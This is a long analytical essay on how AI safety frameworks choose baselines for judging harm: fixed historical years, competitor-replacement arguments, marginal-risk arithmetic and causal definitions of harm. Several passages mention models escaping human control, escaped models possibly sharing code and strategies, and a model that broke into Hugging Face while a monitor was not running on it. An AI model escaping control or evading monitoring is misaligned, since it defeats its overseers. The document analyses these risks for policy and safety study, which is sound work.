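Several companies have written a year into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling models that could cause severe harm, uses 2021 in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. One of its five criteria for tracking a danger closely is that the danger be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently bring about the outcome without advanced AI, using "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)". The threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability uses the same year. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model.

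One way to grade an AI is to measure what it adds to the tools of 2021. This amount doesn't decrease when a rival releases a similar model.

The same framework uses a different year, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. The "High" threshold is a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". A model can reach the higher "Critical" threshold by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Researchers in 2024 already had chatbots that could write code, so this baseline includes some help from modern AI, while the biological baseline excludes nearly all of it. The cybersecurity thresholds specify no year and instead describe what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown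 flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline in at least one later document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks repeat the wording about tools available in 2021. The framework does not repeat the 2024 baseline. Its tiers for loss of control compare the model with expert humans, without giving a date.

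OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the main framework, is also changing. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, a judgement it still made using the Preparedness Framework. The cybersecurity thresholds don't mention a year, so that decision did not test the 2021 baseline.

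Anthropic used a different fixed baseline, 2023, when assessing a model's risk before adding safeguards, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. Both companies also had clauses that let them adjust their safeguards in response to competitors' models. A policy can therefore use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

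The Forum's survey also shows that companies can use the same phrase with different baselines. Meta, like OpenAI, asked whether an outcome was "net new", and OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly inspired its criteria. But Meta counted other advanced AI models among the existing tools. Suppose one company's model makes a new kind of attack possible, and a second company then builds a model that makes it equally easy. The attack is still net new under OpenAI's definition, because nobody could carry it out with the tools of 2021, but not under Meta's, because the first company's model already makes it possible.

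### Which date, and whose past

Any particular date looks arbitrary. Turner offered the early 21st century only as an example, and companies have chosen 2021 and 2023 for their own purposes. AI changed a great deal even between those two years. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early large language model, by 2021, and the public could use the much more capable GPT-4 by the end of 2023. A model that helps a novice exactly as much as GPT-4 did would show a gain over the tools of 2021 but none over those of December 2023.

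Two baselines set in the same year can contain different technology. Alaga and Chen use "2023-level technology" as an example of a world without modern AI. Williams and colleagues, explaining marginal risk, give the example of people who have only the models available in 2023. A policy with a 2023 baseline needs to specify whether the baseline includes the AI models available that year.

The choice of date matters less when the change is large. If attainable utility was between 90 and 105 throughout the first 20 years of the century, a fall to 60 is a serious loss whichever year one picks. But if a system leaves people at 97, a critic and a defender can each find a year that supports their view. Testers can report the result for several dates, and if the verdict changes, the case is close. Companies can also commit to a date before testing. Neither practice makes one year uniquely correct,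 but a somewhat arbitrary standard can still be useful, just as a speed limit of 50 is useful as long as drivers can't change it to suit themselves.

A more serious objection is that this baseline gives very little protection to people who were badly off in the early 21st century. In 2000 more than a quarter of the world's population lived in extreme poverty. An average attainable utility of 100 could include someone at 20. Suppose her level had risen to 60 by the time an AI reduced it to 30. Measured against the historical baseline, she has gained 10 points, although she has just lost half of what she had. Similarly, a patient whose disease became treatable in 2019 would be no worse off than the baseline after losing access to the treatment.

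Turner could reply that his condition only sets a minimum, so he was using the earlier world to measure a loss, not as an ideal. That answers the charge of nostalgia, but under the fixed baseline the person who falls from 60 to 30 still has no grounds for complaint. She has grounds only if we compare her position with what it would have been without this AI, or with the best she had reached before. The fixed baseline can protect her only if it is combined with one of those comparisons.

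### A frozen past or one that continues

The comparison world could be the earlier world as it was, or that world developed to the present without AI. Comparing today with 2005 as it was includes the effects of everything that has happened since, from pandemics and wars to better medicine. The Frontier Model Forum raises this as an objection to fixed standards, pointing out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

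In the click-maximizer story, suppose that ordinary progress would have raised attainable utility from 100 to 108 if nobody had deployed AI. Since it fell to 60 instead, AI caused a loss of 48 points, not 40. If a war would have lowered it to 85 without AI, then AI caused a loss of only 25. The 40-point drop from the frozen world correctly describes how far people have fallen, but it doesn't measure AI's effect.

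The same ambiguity affects the 2021 baseline for biological weapons. Suppose laboratory equipment has become cheaper and easier to use since then. If testers give one group of novices the model and today's equipment, and another group only the tools of 2021, the difference between the groups will include the effect of the newer equipment. If both groups use 2021 equipment, the test isolates the model's effect but misses any danger from combining the model with newer equipment. Giving both groups today's equipment and only one group the model avoids both problems, but the baseline is then today's world without the model, which is not strictly a 2021 baseline.

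*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes roughly this approach, but its baseline is the risk when nobody uses a large language model, rather than the risk in a particular year. To estimate that baseline, analysts break a scenario into parts, such as how often people attempt an attack and how often they succeed, and estimate each part from historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' advice. They then estimate how much the use of language models adds to the risk.

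The method treats scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI differently from cyberattacks, which were happening long before language models existed. Nobody could lose control of an advanced AI before there was one, so the risk in the pre-AI world is zero, and the marginal risk against that world equals the absolute risk. This is true whether the comparison world is frozen at the earlier time or continues without advanced AI.

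Outside such cases, the best reply to the objection is to match the baseline to the question. A frozen past shows how much people's circumstances have changed, but working out how much of that change AI caused requires a continuing past. The continuing past is harder to defend because it never happened, and much of the appeal of Turner's proposal was that the early 21st century was real and left records.

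### Collman's systems X and Y

Collman objects that a world in which no powerful optimizer ever exists is not clearly defined, since people might become that powerful without AI. This objection also applies to the continuing past, but not to a frozen past. The early 21st century contained governments, large companies and some fairly simple software, and we can compare today with it without a theory of what counts as a powerful optimizer.

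Fixing the baseline at an earlier time also helps with Collman's example, in which system X meets a baseline of no powerful AI, lets another group build system Y, and then has to defend what Y makes irreversible. The problem arises because the baseline changes partway through, from a world with no powerful AI to one that already contains Y's changes.

Suppose there are three goals, each with an attainable utility of 100 in the early 21st century. Y produces the first line below. X is powerful enough to undo Y's work, which would produce the second line.

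$$\text{keep Y's changes: } (900,\, 105,\, 105)$$

$$\text{undo them: } (400,\, 400,\, 400)$$

Undoing the changes would lower the first goal from 900 to 400, so X must not undo them if we compare with the world in which X is off. If we keep comparing with the early 21st century, X may undo them, because 400 is still well above the early level of 100 for every goal. A permanently fixed baseline therefore removes X's duty to defend Y.

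But the fixed baseline also permits X to leave everything as it is, because 900, 105 and 105 are all above 100. It permitted Y to make the changes for the same reason. It would even let X destroy all the gains and return everyone to 100. Collman's point applies here too, that people who want AI to achieve some moderate level for every goal should state that level. The early 21st century is one way of choosing the number, but coming from a real period doesn't justify a number that is too low.

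### A world that nobody can choose

The remaining objection is that returning to the early 21st century is not an option. A company deciding whether to switch on the aligned AI can have a world at 62 if it does or 60 if it doesn't. Learning that both are below 100 doesn't help it choose, and a rule against deploying anything that leaves people below 100 would lead it to choose the worse one.

People often have good reasons to compare their situation with one they can't return to. A doctor who tests a patient's hearing after an accident wants to know how good it was before, even if no treatment can restore it. Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to know how large the stocks had once been because that knowledge affects how much recovery they aim for. In the click-maximizer story, someone who knows only that the aligned AI adds 2 points may think things are going well. Learning about the missing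 40 may lead them to look for ways to remove the click maximizers.

The earlier world was also an option before anyone switched on the first click maximizer, because people could have kept attainable utility at 100 by leaving the maximizer off. If they had agreed then that no series of deployments could take anyone below 98, they would have allowed the first small loss but stopped the decline soon afterwards. A fixed baseline is therefore most useful when people adopt it early and apply it to the whole series.

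The effect of a fixed baseline also depends on who adopts it. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a developer with a fixed standard would fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and that no developer could keep to such a standard for long without industry-wide or international rules. A single company can't hold the world at 98 when its competitors are free to lower it. A government with authority over all of them, or several governments acting together, might be able to. They might even restore some of what people had lost, by requiring companies to switch off systems that are already running.

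## Comparing with the world in which a rival deploys a bad system instead

A company that cannot stop its competitors may conclude that leaving its own system off would spare people nothing, because somebody else would deploy one that is just as bad or worse. The replacement baseline builds this reasoning into the comparison world, which is why the company's click maximizer, at 57, scored 7 points higher than the rival's, at 50.

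### When the comparison world is already lost

The extreme case is the one that Turner mentioned in passing, in which an unfriendly AI is about to arrive and people are "already doomed in off". Attainable utility in the switched-off world is then 0 for every goal. If nothing can score lower than that, his condition shrinks to

$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S$$

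Every possible AI now passes this test, whether it would leave people at 90 or kill everyone. Anyone choosing between those two AIs could still see that their outcomes differ by 90 points.

This happens only if doom is almost certain. If people had a 10% chance of escaping it, and an attainable utility of 100 if they did, their expected attainable utility with the AI off would be 10, and an AI that kills everyone would fail. With a 1% chance, it would be 1. That AI would still fail the strict condition and the 98% version that Turner and Collman agreed on, which would require at least 0.98, but it would pass if the tolerance were a fixed number of points, such as 2. A fixed tolerance therefore gives people less protection when their prospects are worse.

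Timing also matters. If the unfriendly AI would take another eleven months to arrive, an AI that kills everyone today deprives people of those months. Turner's payoff functions score only the endings of the game, so this loss counts under the condition only for goals whose payoffs depend on how long people lived.

In Turner's other case, people leave one AI off and then switch on a second that destroys the world. That baseline is easier to dismiss as silly because the same people make both choices. They could switch on neither AI, so they can't excuse the first by pointing to what they would have done with the second. Similarly, a burglar has still robbed a house's owner even if he would otherwise have burned the house down. But if the second AI belongs to a rival, the people in charge of the first can't choose a world with neither, so the comparison is harder to dismiss.

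### The excuse that somebody else would do it

Turner wanted to understand how people lose autonomy, and comparing their situation with a ruined world doesn't help with that. A company deciding whether to deploy has a different purpose. If its rival really would deploy a bad system instead, the company can bring about a world at 57 by deploying or a world at 50 by refusing, and the people living there would prefer 57. On this view, a decision is only as bad as the difference it makes, and refusing would leave other people 7 points worse off to keep the company's record clean.

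Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (cited here in its 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) discusses a scientist who is considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover, a philosopher, observed that anyone who accepts this excuse will struggle to name an act too bad to defend in the same way, since somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he thought the excuse very hard to refute for people who, like him, judge decisions by their consequences.

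A common answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this no help, partly because of an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. A proper description of the scientist's act has to include everything that affects its consequences, including the equally qualified person who would otherwise take the job. We would then be asking what would happen if scientists accepted such jobs whenever somebody else would have accepted them anyway, and again it would make no difference. We can leave the other person out of the description, but then acting on the answer may be dangerous. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and be the only one to do so.

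Glover had more hope for a reply that looks at all the consequences, including side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful research instead, which the person who takes the job might not have bothered to do. Refusing on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible must keep up the pretence for years, and Glover doubted that people can easily confine lying to one part of their lives.

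These side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover accepted that taking the job could be the better choice for an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. But he added that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with what everyone else was doing. A leading AI company is closer to Russell's position than to the scientist's, because competitors, governments and possible recruits notice what it does.

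Glover also thought people underrated a side effect he called a spiral, in which each act makes others more likely to act the same way. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and still fewer people buy it. Where a spiral begins and how fast it will go are hard to tell, but the eventual harm can be very large. Other people's conduct in a spiral depends partly on one's own, so anyone who says that somebody else will do it anyway is wrong to treat that conduct as fixed.

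Some people would refuse the job even if every side effect favoured taking it. Glover named their view after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not with his help. Glover objected that people who follow this principle avoid taking part in wrongdoing while others suffer the consequences. Still, the principle takes account of who does the harm, which the replacement baseline leaves out by design.

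Glover considered the objection that the results would be disastrous if everybody reasoned about consequences in this way, since most people are not subtle thinkers and tend to favour themselves. One of his replies was that a person can consistently follow a morality in secret. This reply does not work for AI companies, because they publish their safety policies. If a company announces that it may relax its safeguards when others do, its competitors know what to expect.

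### Whether deploying keeps the rival out

Glover's example has only one vacancy, so the scientist who takes the job keeps somebody else out of it. A company that releases a model usually doesn't prevent its rivals from releasing theirs.

People start at 60 points. They lose 3 if the company runs its click-maximizer and 10 if the rival runs its own. If both systems run and the losses add up, people lose 13.

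| What the rival does | If the company deploys | If the company doesn't | Difference the company makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys whatever the company does, or has already deployed | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| Deploys only if the company doesn't | 57 | 50 | +7 |
| Deploys only if the company does | 47 | 60 | −13 |

A rival system that already exists, or that will arrive regardless of what the company does, is part of both worlds, so it belongs in the not-deployed baseline and gives the company no credit. The company's system takes the place of something worse only if the rival would deploy its system when the company doesn't release one, but not when it does. The company's release could also lead the rival to deploy when it otherwise wouldn't have, perhaps by convincing it that waiting is too risky.

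In practice nobody knows which row applies. Let *p* be the chance that the rival deploys if the company doesn't, and *q* the chance that it deploys if the company does. The expected difference is

$$-3 + 10\,(p - q)$$

Deploying does good only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.3. A high *p* isn't enough, although that is what people who use this excuse tend to argue for. If the rival is 95% likely to deploy when the company holds back and 90% likely when it doesn't, deploying still leaves people 2.5 points worse off. The company has to show that its own release would make the rival's much less likely. That could be true when only one supplier can win a contract, or when an AI is so powerful that whoever builds it first can stop everyone else, but it is harder to believe about one more chatbot.

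### Competitors in company policies

Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. They found that at least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

AI companies differ in how they take other developers' models into account. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon similarly compares a model with public research and existing tools, which may or may not include other companies' models. Meta places a model above its critical threshold only if a particular threat "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models could both fall below the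 threshold, because each could enable the threat without the other. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but may still lower the security around a model if publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave reasons for their clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support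 that claim.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By May 2025 the exception was much wider. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

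Both companies compare keeping strong safeguards with weakening them, and the lax rival's model is available in either case. Neither claimed that releasing its own model would keep the rival's off the market. So these clauses use a not-deployed baseline that includes a bad competitor, and they depend on the claim that once one poorly guarded model has been released, a second adds very little harm.

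Anthropic has since made competitors' behaviour central to its policy, where before it was only grounds for an exception. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, though the May 2025 exception had weakened that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its argument resembles Glover's example of the country that disarms by itself. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would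 set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

The policy also restricts how the company may use such arguments. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible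 for the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
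| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This table doesn't include the case that Turner and Collman argued about, in which a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case. It does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table, and it added a clarification to that effect in April. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

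A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The baseline for the doubling is the pace of earlier progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it was far faster than it would have been without AI tools. A large contribution from AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere would therefore not trigger the delays that the appendix promises.

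OpenAI's policy is less settled. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach on 28 May, less than three months before it announced the rewrite. Constantin reported that most of the document dated from December 2023. The conditions for lowering safeguards described above come from the version in force before the rewrite. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for three stages: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. Several of these protections are meant to stop OpenAI's own models from escaping or misbehaving, and a competitor's carelessness barely reduces the harm from such failures.

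### Whether matching a laxer rival adds risk

A company that cites a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own has to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these is hard to show.

Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company has much less information about a competitor's model. Published test results may be exaggerated or not comparable, and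 some safeguards can't be seen from outside. If the company overestimates what the competitor's model can do or underestimates its safeguards, it will lower its own protections without good reason.

Suppose it gets both judgements right. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the total risk to stay the same in cases of deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon.

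The first is awareness. People who want to do harm must know about the competitor's poorly guarded model, and they may not. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one is famous and well guarded and the other is obscure and poorly guarded. Of 100 would-be attackers, 30 know about the obscure model and 70 would only ever try the famous one. At first, only the 30 get help. If the famous model's developer lowers its safeguards to match the competitor's, all 100 do.

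Switching must also be easy. It often is, but running an open-weight model takes hardware and some skill, and an attacker who already uses the famous model may never switch. Finally, using both models together must not be more useful than using either one alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is the least likely of the three to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it.

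The claim that a second lax model adds little is most convincing when an equally capable open-weight model is well known, easy to run and has no meaningful safeguards. Google DeepMind makes the related point that some protections do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Securing a model's weights against theft achieves little if thieves can download something just as good. Williams and colleagues mention a parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study may add relatively little risk.

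Even there the reasoning covers only some of the risk. Another laboratory with the virus doesn't make it much easier for a terrorist to obtain, but it does add a place the virus can leak from. Accidents with AI are similar. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or worsens a user's delusions, the harm grows with the number of people who use chatbots like it, and a competitor's bad chatbot doesn't protect the company's own users.

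For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and say that a second such model could double the probability. If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. More generally, if a company's model has a chance *a* of causing a disaster and everyone else's models together have a chance *r*, then the company adds

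$$a\,(1 - r)$$

When both risks are 1%, the company adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would add with no competitors. Competitors' recklessness is a good excuse only when *r* is large, and a complete one when *r* reaches 1, as in Turner's already doomed world. The formula would overstate the risk the second model adds if developers use similar methods and one hidden flaw would make both models fail together. It would instead understate that risk if escaped models help each other, and Williams and colleagues suggest that they might exchange code and strategies.

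### The race to the bottom

The comparison so far takes the competitor's safeguards as fixed. But if every company bases its safeguards on the others', the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it is a spiral in Glover's sense. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor has killed more passengers.

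Developers face real pressure to drop safeguards because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%, according to Constantin. A competitor that does without it can train more cheaply, and each company that drops such a safeguard makes it harder for the rest to keep theirs. Glover distinguished shirking that burdens others, such as no longer helping to push a car, from shirking that doesn't, such as not voting. A developer that drops its safeguards is like the person who stops pushing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that people who care about fairness think shirking is wrong even when it burdens nobody, but they don't need that stronger claim to criticize a developer that drops its safeguards.

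Strict safeguards can also bring commercial advantages. Williams and colleagues mention customers' trust, easier recruitment and a head start when regulation arrives. They suspect that companies worry about competitive disadvantage, though none of the frameworks they studied gives it as a reason for lowering safeguards.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race, and it would partly work if everyone measured safeguards accurately. Suppose one company lets its safeguards fall from 90 to 40 on an invented scale. Others with a promise like OpenAI's could then go down to 41. One careless company would have lowered everybody's standard by about half, but the decline would stop there.

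Without accurate measurement, the decline might not stop. Suppose two companies both start at 90 and neither has defected, but each sees only part of what the other does and rates it 5 points too low. Company A sees B at 85 and moves down to 86. B then sees A at 81 and moves to 82, and A, seeing B at 77, moves to 78. Each sincerely believes it is the more careful company. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation to prevent such mistakes, and whether that works depends largely on how strictly the company applies the requirement.

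### Three developers at 2.88 points each

A critic of marginal risk argued online that the idea can't excuse much. The critic reasoned that because there are only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is still unacceptable. A reader replied with a case in which the marginal risk is far smaller.

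Three developers are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and a 10% chance of having aligned the system well enough by then that it doesn't kill everyone. All three are equally likely to succeed first, and the first system determines whether everyone dies, because an aligned system would stop later ones from doing harm. The reader gave the totals for two and three developers, and the rest of the table follows from the same assumptions.

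| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds so little because it changes the outcome only if both of the others fail, which happens 4% of the time. In those cases it has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of getting alignment wrong:

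$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.0288$$

But which of the three developers counts as "the third" is arbitrary. Each can treat the other two as given and calculate that its own project adds 2.88 points. The three figures add up to 8.64, which leaves more than 80 points of risk that no developer counts as its own. A rule that allowed any project adding less than 3 points would let all three go ahead, and everyone would probably die.

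The critic accepted the correction and noted that the simpler estimate works better when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97%, and the last developer adds 0.98 percentage points, or about a third of it. Marginal risk is therefore most misleading when the risks are largest.

The example also assumes that a third developer doesn't affect how the other two behave. If its arrival made all three hurry, and each one's chance of getting alignment right fell from 10% to 5%, the total would rise to 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 points.

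### What the defenders can say

Another participant in the same discussion objected that nobody justifies building such systems by saying that one more adds little risk, and that the people who build them think they are improving the odds. Suppose, in the three-developer example, that the third developer has a 50% chance of aligning its system, while the other two still have 10%. The chance that everyone dies is then about 76%, roughly 10 points lower than if the third had stayed out. This is a better defence than claiming to make no difference, because the developer claims to reduce the risk.

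Being slightly more careful than the others would not be enough, because by joining, the third developer also raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 96% to 99.2%. To make up for that and for the times when its own system comes first but is misaligned, it needs about a 19% chance of getting alignment right, nearly twice its rivals' chance. Nobody can currently measure such chances, and each of the three may believe that it is the careful one. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competition makes this worse.

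Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company can fairly call those risks unavoidable, since it can't switch off anyone else's model, but the companies as a group can't. None of the three developers can prevent the other two projects alone, but together they could prevent all three. A government that can regulate all three developers shouldn't use the replacement baseline to excuse any one of them, because it doesn't have to take the other two projects as given.

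The critic pointed out that with risks this high, the developers' interests may not even conflict. A developer that understood it was running a 72% risk of killing everyone, itself included, would presumably prefer that nobody went ahead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who do best if they all hunt a stag together, but who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others will turn up. Each developer lacks assurance that the others will hold back too. Anthropic's promise to match competitors who can show that they have contained the risk offers some assurance, but the promise lapses if even one relevant competitor can't show this.

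## Judging harm by its cause or against an absolute limit

When the company's click maximizer keeps out a rival's worse one, people end up at 57 instead of 50. But they were at 60 before, and the company's system caused the 3-point drop. The replacement baseline counts only the gain of 7. To count the loss as well, we need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on a single answer to what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers have long argued about how to write such a definition, and in 2022 two groups of computer scientists expressed competing versions mathematically.

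### Batman's heart attack and other hard cases

Much of the argument starts from the *counterfactual comparative account*, which holds that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm. It closely resembles the *but-for test* in law, under which a defendant caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The not-deployed and replacement baselines both apply the counterfactual comparative account to AI.

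Philosophers have found several kinds of case in which the account seems to give the wrong answer, including *preemption*. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

The account implies that some omissions are harmful when they seem not to be. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, even though Batman only failed to do him a favour.

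Acts that prevent something worse are harder still, because people intuitively see some of them as harmful and others not. In one example from Richens and colleagues, Bob has two dollars, and a thief called Alice steals one of them, which prevents Eve, a better thief, from taking both. The account implies that Alice left Bob a dollar better off, although most people would say that she harmed him. In another example, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Many people would say that Alice did not harm him. A definition that counts the theft as harm by ignoring what Eve would have done may also count the shooting as harm.

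Bradley concluded that harm was "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved ideas.

### Causing an outcome below the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the idea can be saved. Their definition combines a precise test of causation with a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard for judging the outcome. Suppose that X happened and led to outcome o, when X′ could have happened instead. With u for the person's utility and d for the default utility, X *harms* the person if

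- H1: u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default; and
- H2: X rather than X′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

X *strictly harms* the person if it also meets a further condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that X′ would really have led to.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because this test of causation is broader than the but-for test. To find out whether X caused o, Beckers and colleagues change X to X′ while holding some other facts fixed as they really were. If the outcome changes for some choice of those facts, X was a cause. The but-for test is the special case in which they hold no other facts fixed.

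In Batman's case, let H mean that he has a heart attack and C that the cannonball hits him. S means that he dies of the heart attack, K that the cannonball kills him, and D that he is dead. Then

$$S = H, \qquad K = C \text{ and not } S, \qquad D = S \text{ or } K$$

K is false because Batman was already dead when the cannonball arrived. If we hold K false and remove the heart attack, nothing kills him. The heart attack therefore caused his death, even though he would have died without it. Let life have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and set the default at 1. H1 holds because 0 is less than 1, and H2 holds because the heart attack caused death rather than survival. H3 holds because his utility would also have been 0 without the heart attack. So the heart attack strictly harmed him.

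The waiting rival plays the part of the cannonball. Let A be 1 if the company switches on its click maximizer, and let R be 1 if the rival switches on its own, which it does only if the company holds back. With the same losses as before, people's attainable utility is

$$V = 60 - 3A - 10R, \qquad R = 1 - A$$

The company deploys, so A is 1, R is 0 and V is 57. Take 60, the level before either system, as the default.

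| Condition | The company's click maximizer | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the outcome is worse than the default | 57 is less than 60 | Yes |
| H2: deploying caused this outcome rather than a better one | With R held at 0, not deploying gives 60 | Yes |
| H3: the outcome is no better than what would really have followed | Without the deployment the rival steps in, which gives 50 | No |

So the company harms people, even though the rival would have harmed them more. Holding R at 0 removes the company's excuse, and this is legitimate because the rival did not in fact deploy anything. On the counterfactual comparative account, which does not hold R at 0, the comparison is between 57 and 50, and the company does no harm.

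If the rival's system would also have left people at exactly 57, H3 would hold too and the harm would be strict. Under this definition, it is a partial defence that somebody else would have done worse, but no defence that they would have done the same.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate how useful the partial defence is with a case about a self-driving car. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than a collision would have. It has harmed Bob but not strictly harmed him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If alerting him was a real option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict. The definition shows that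 they disagree about what the car could have done, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

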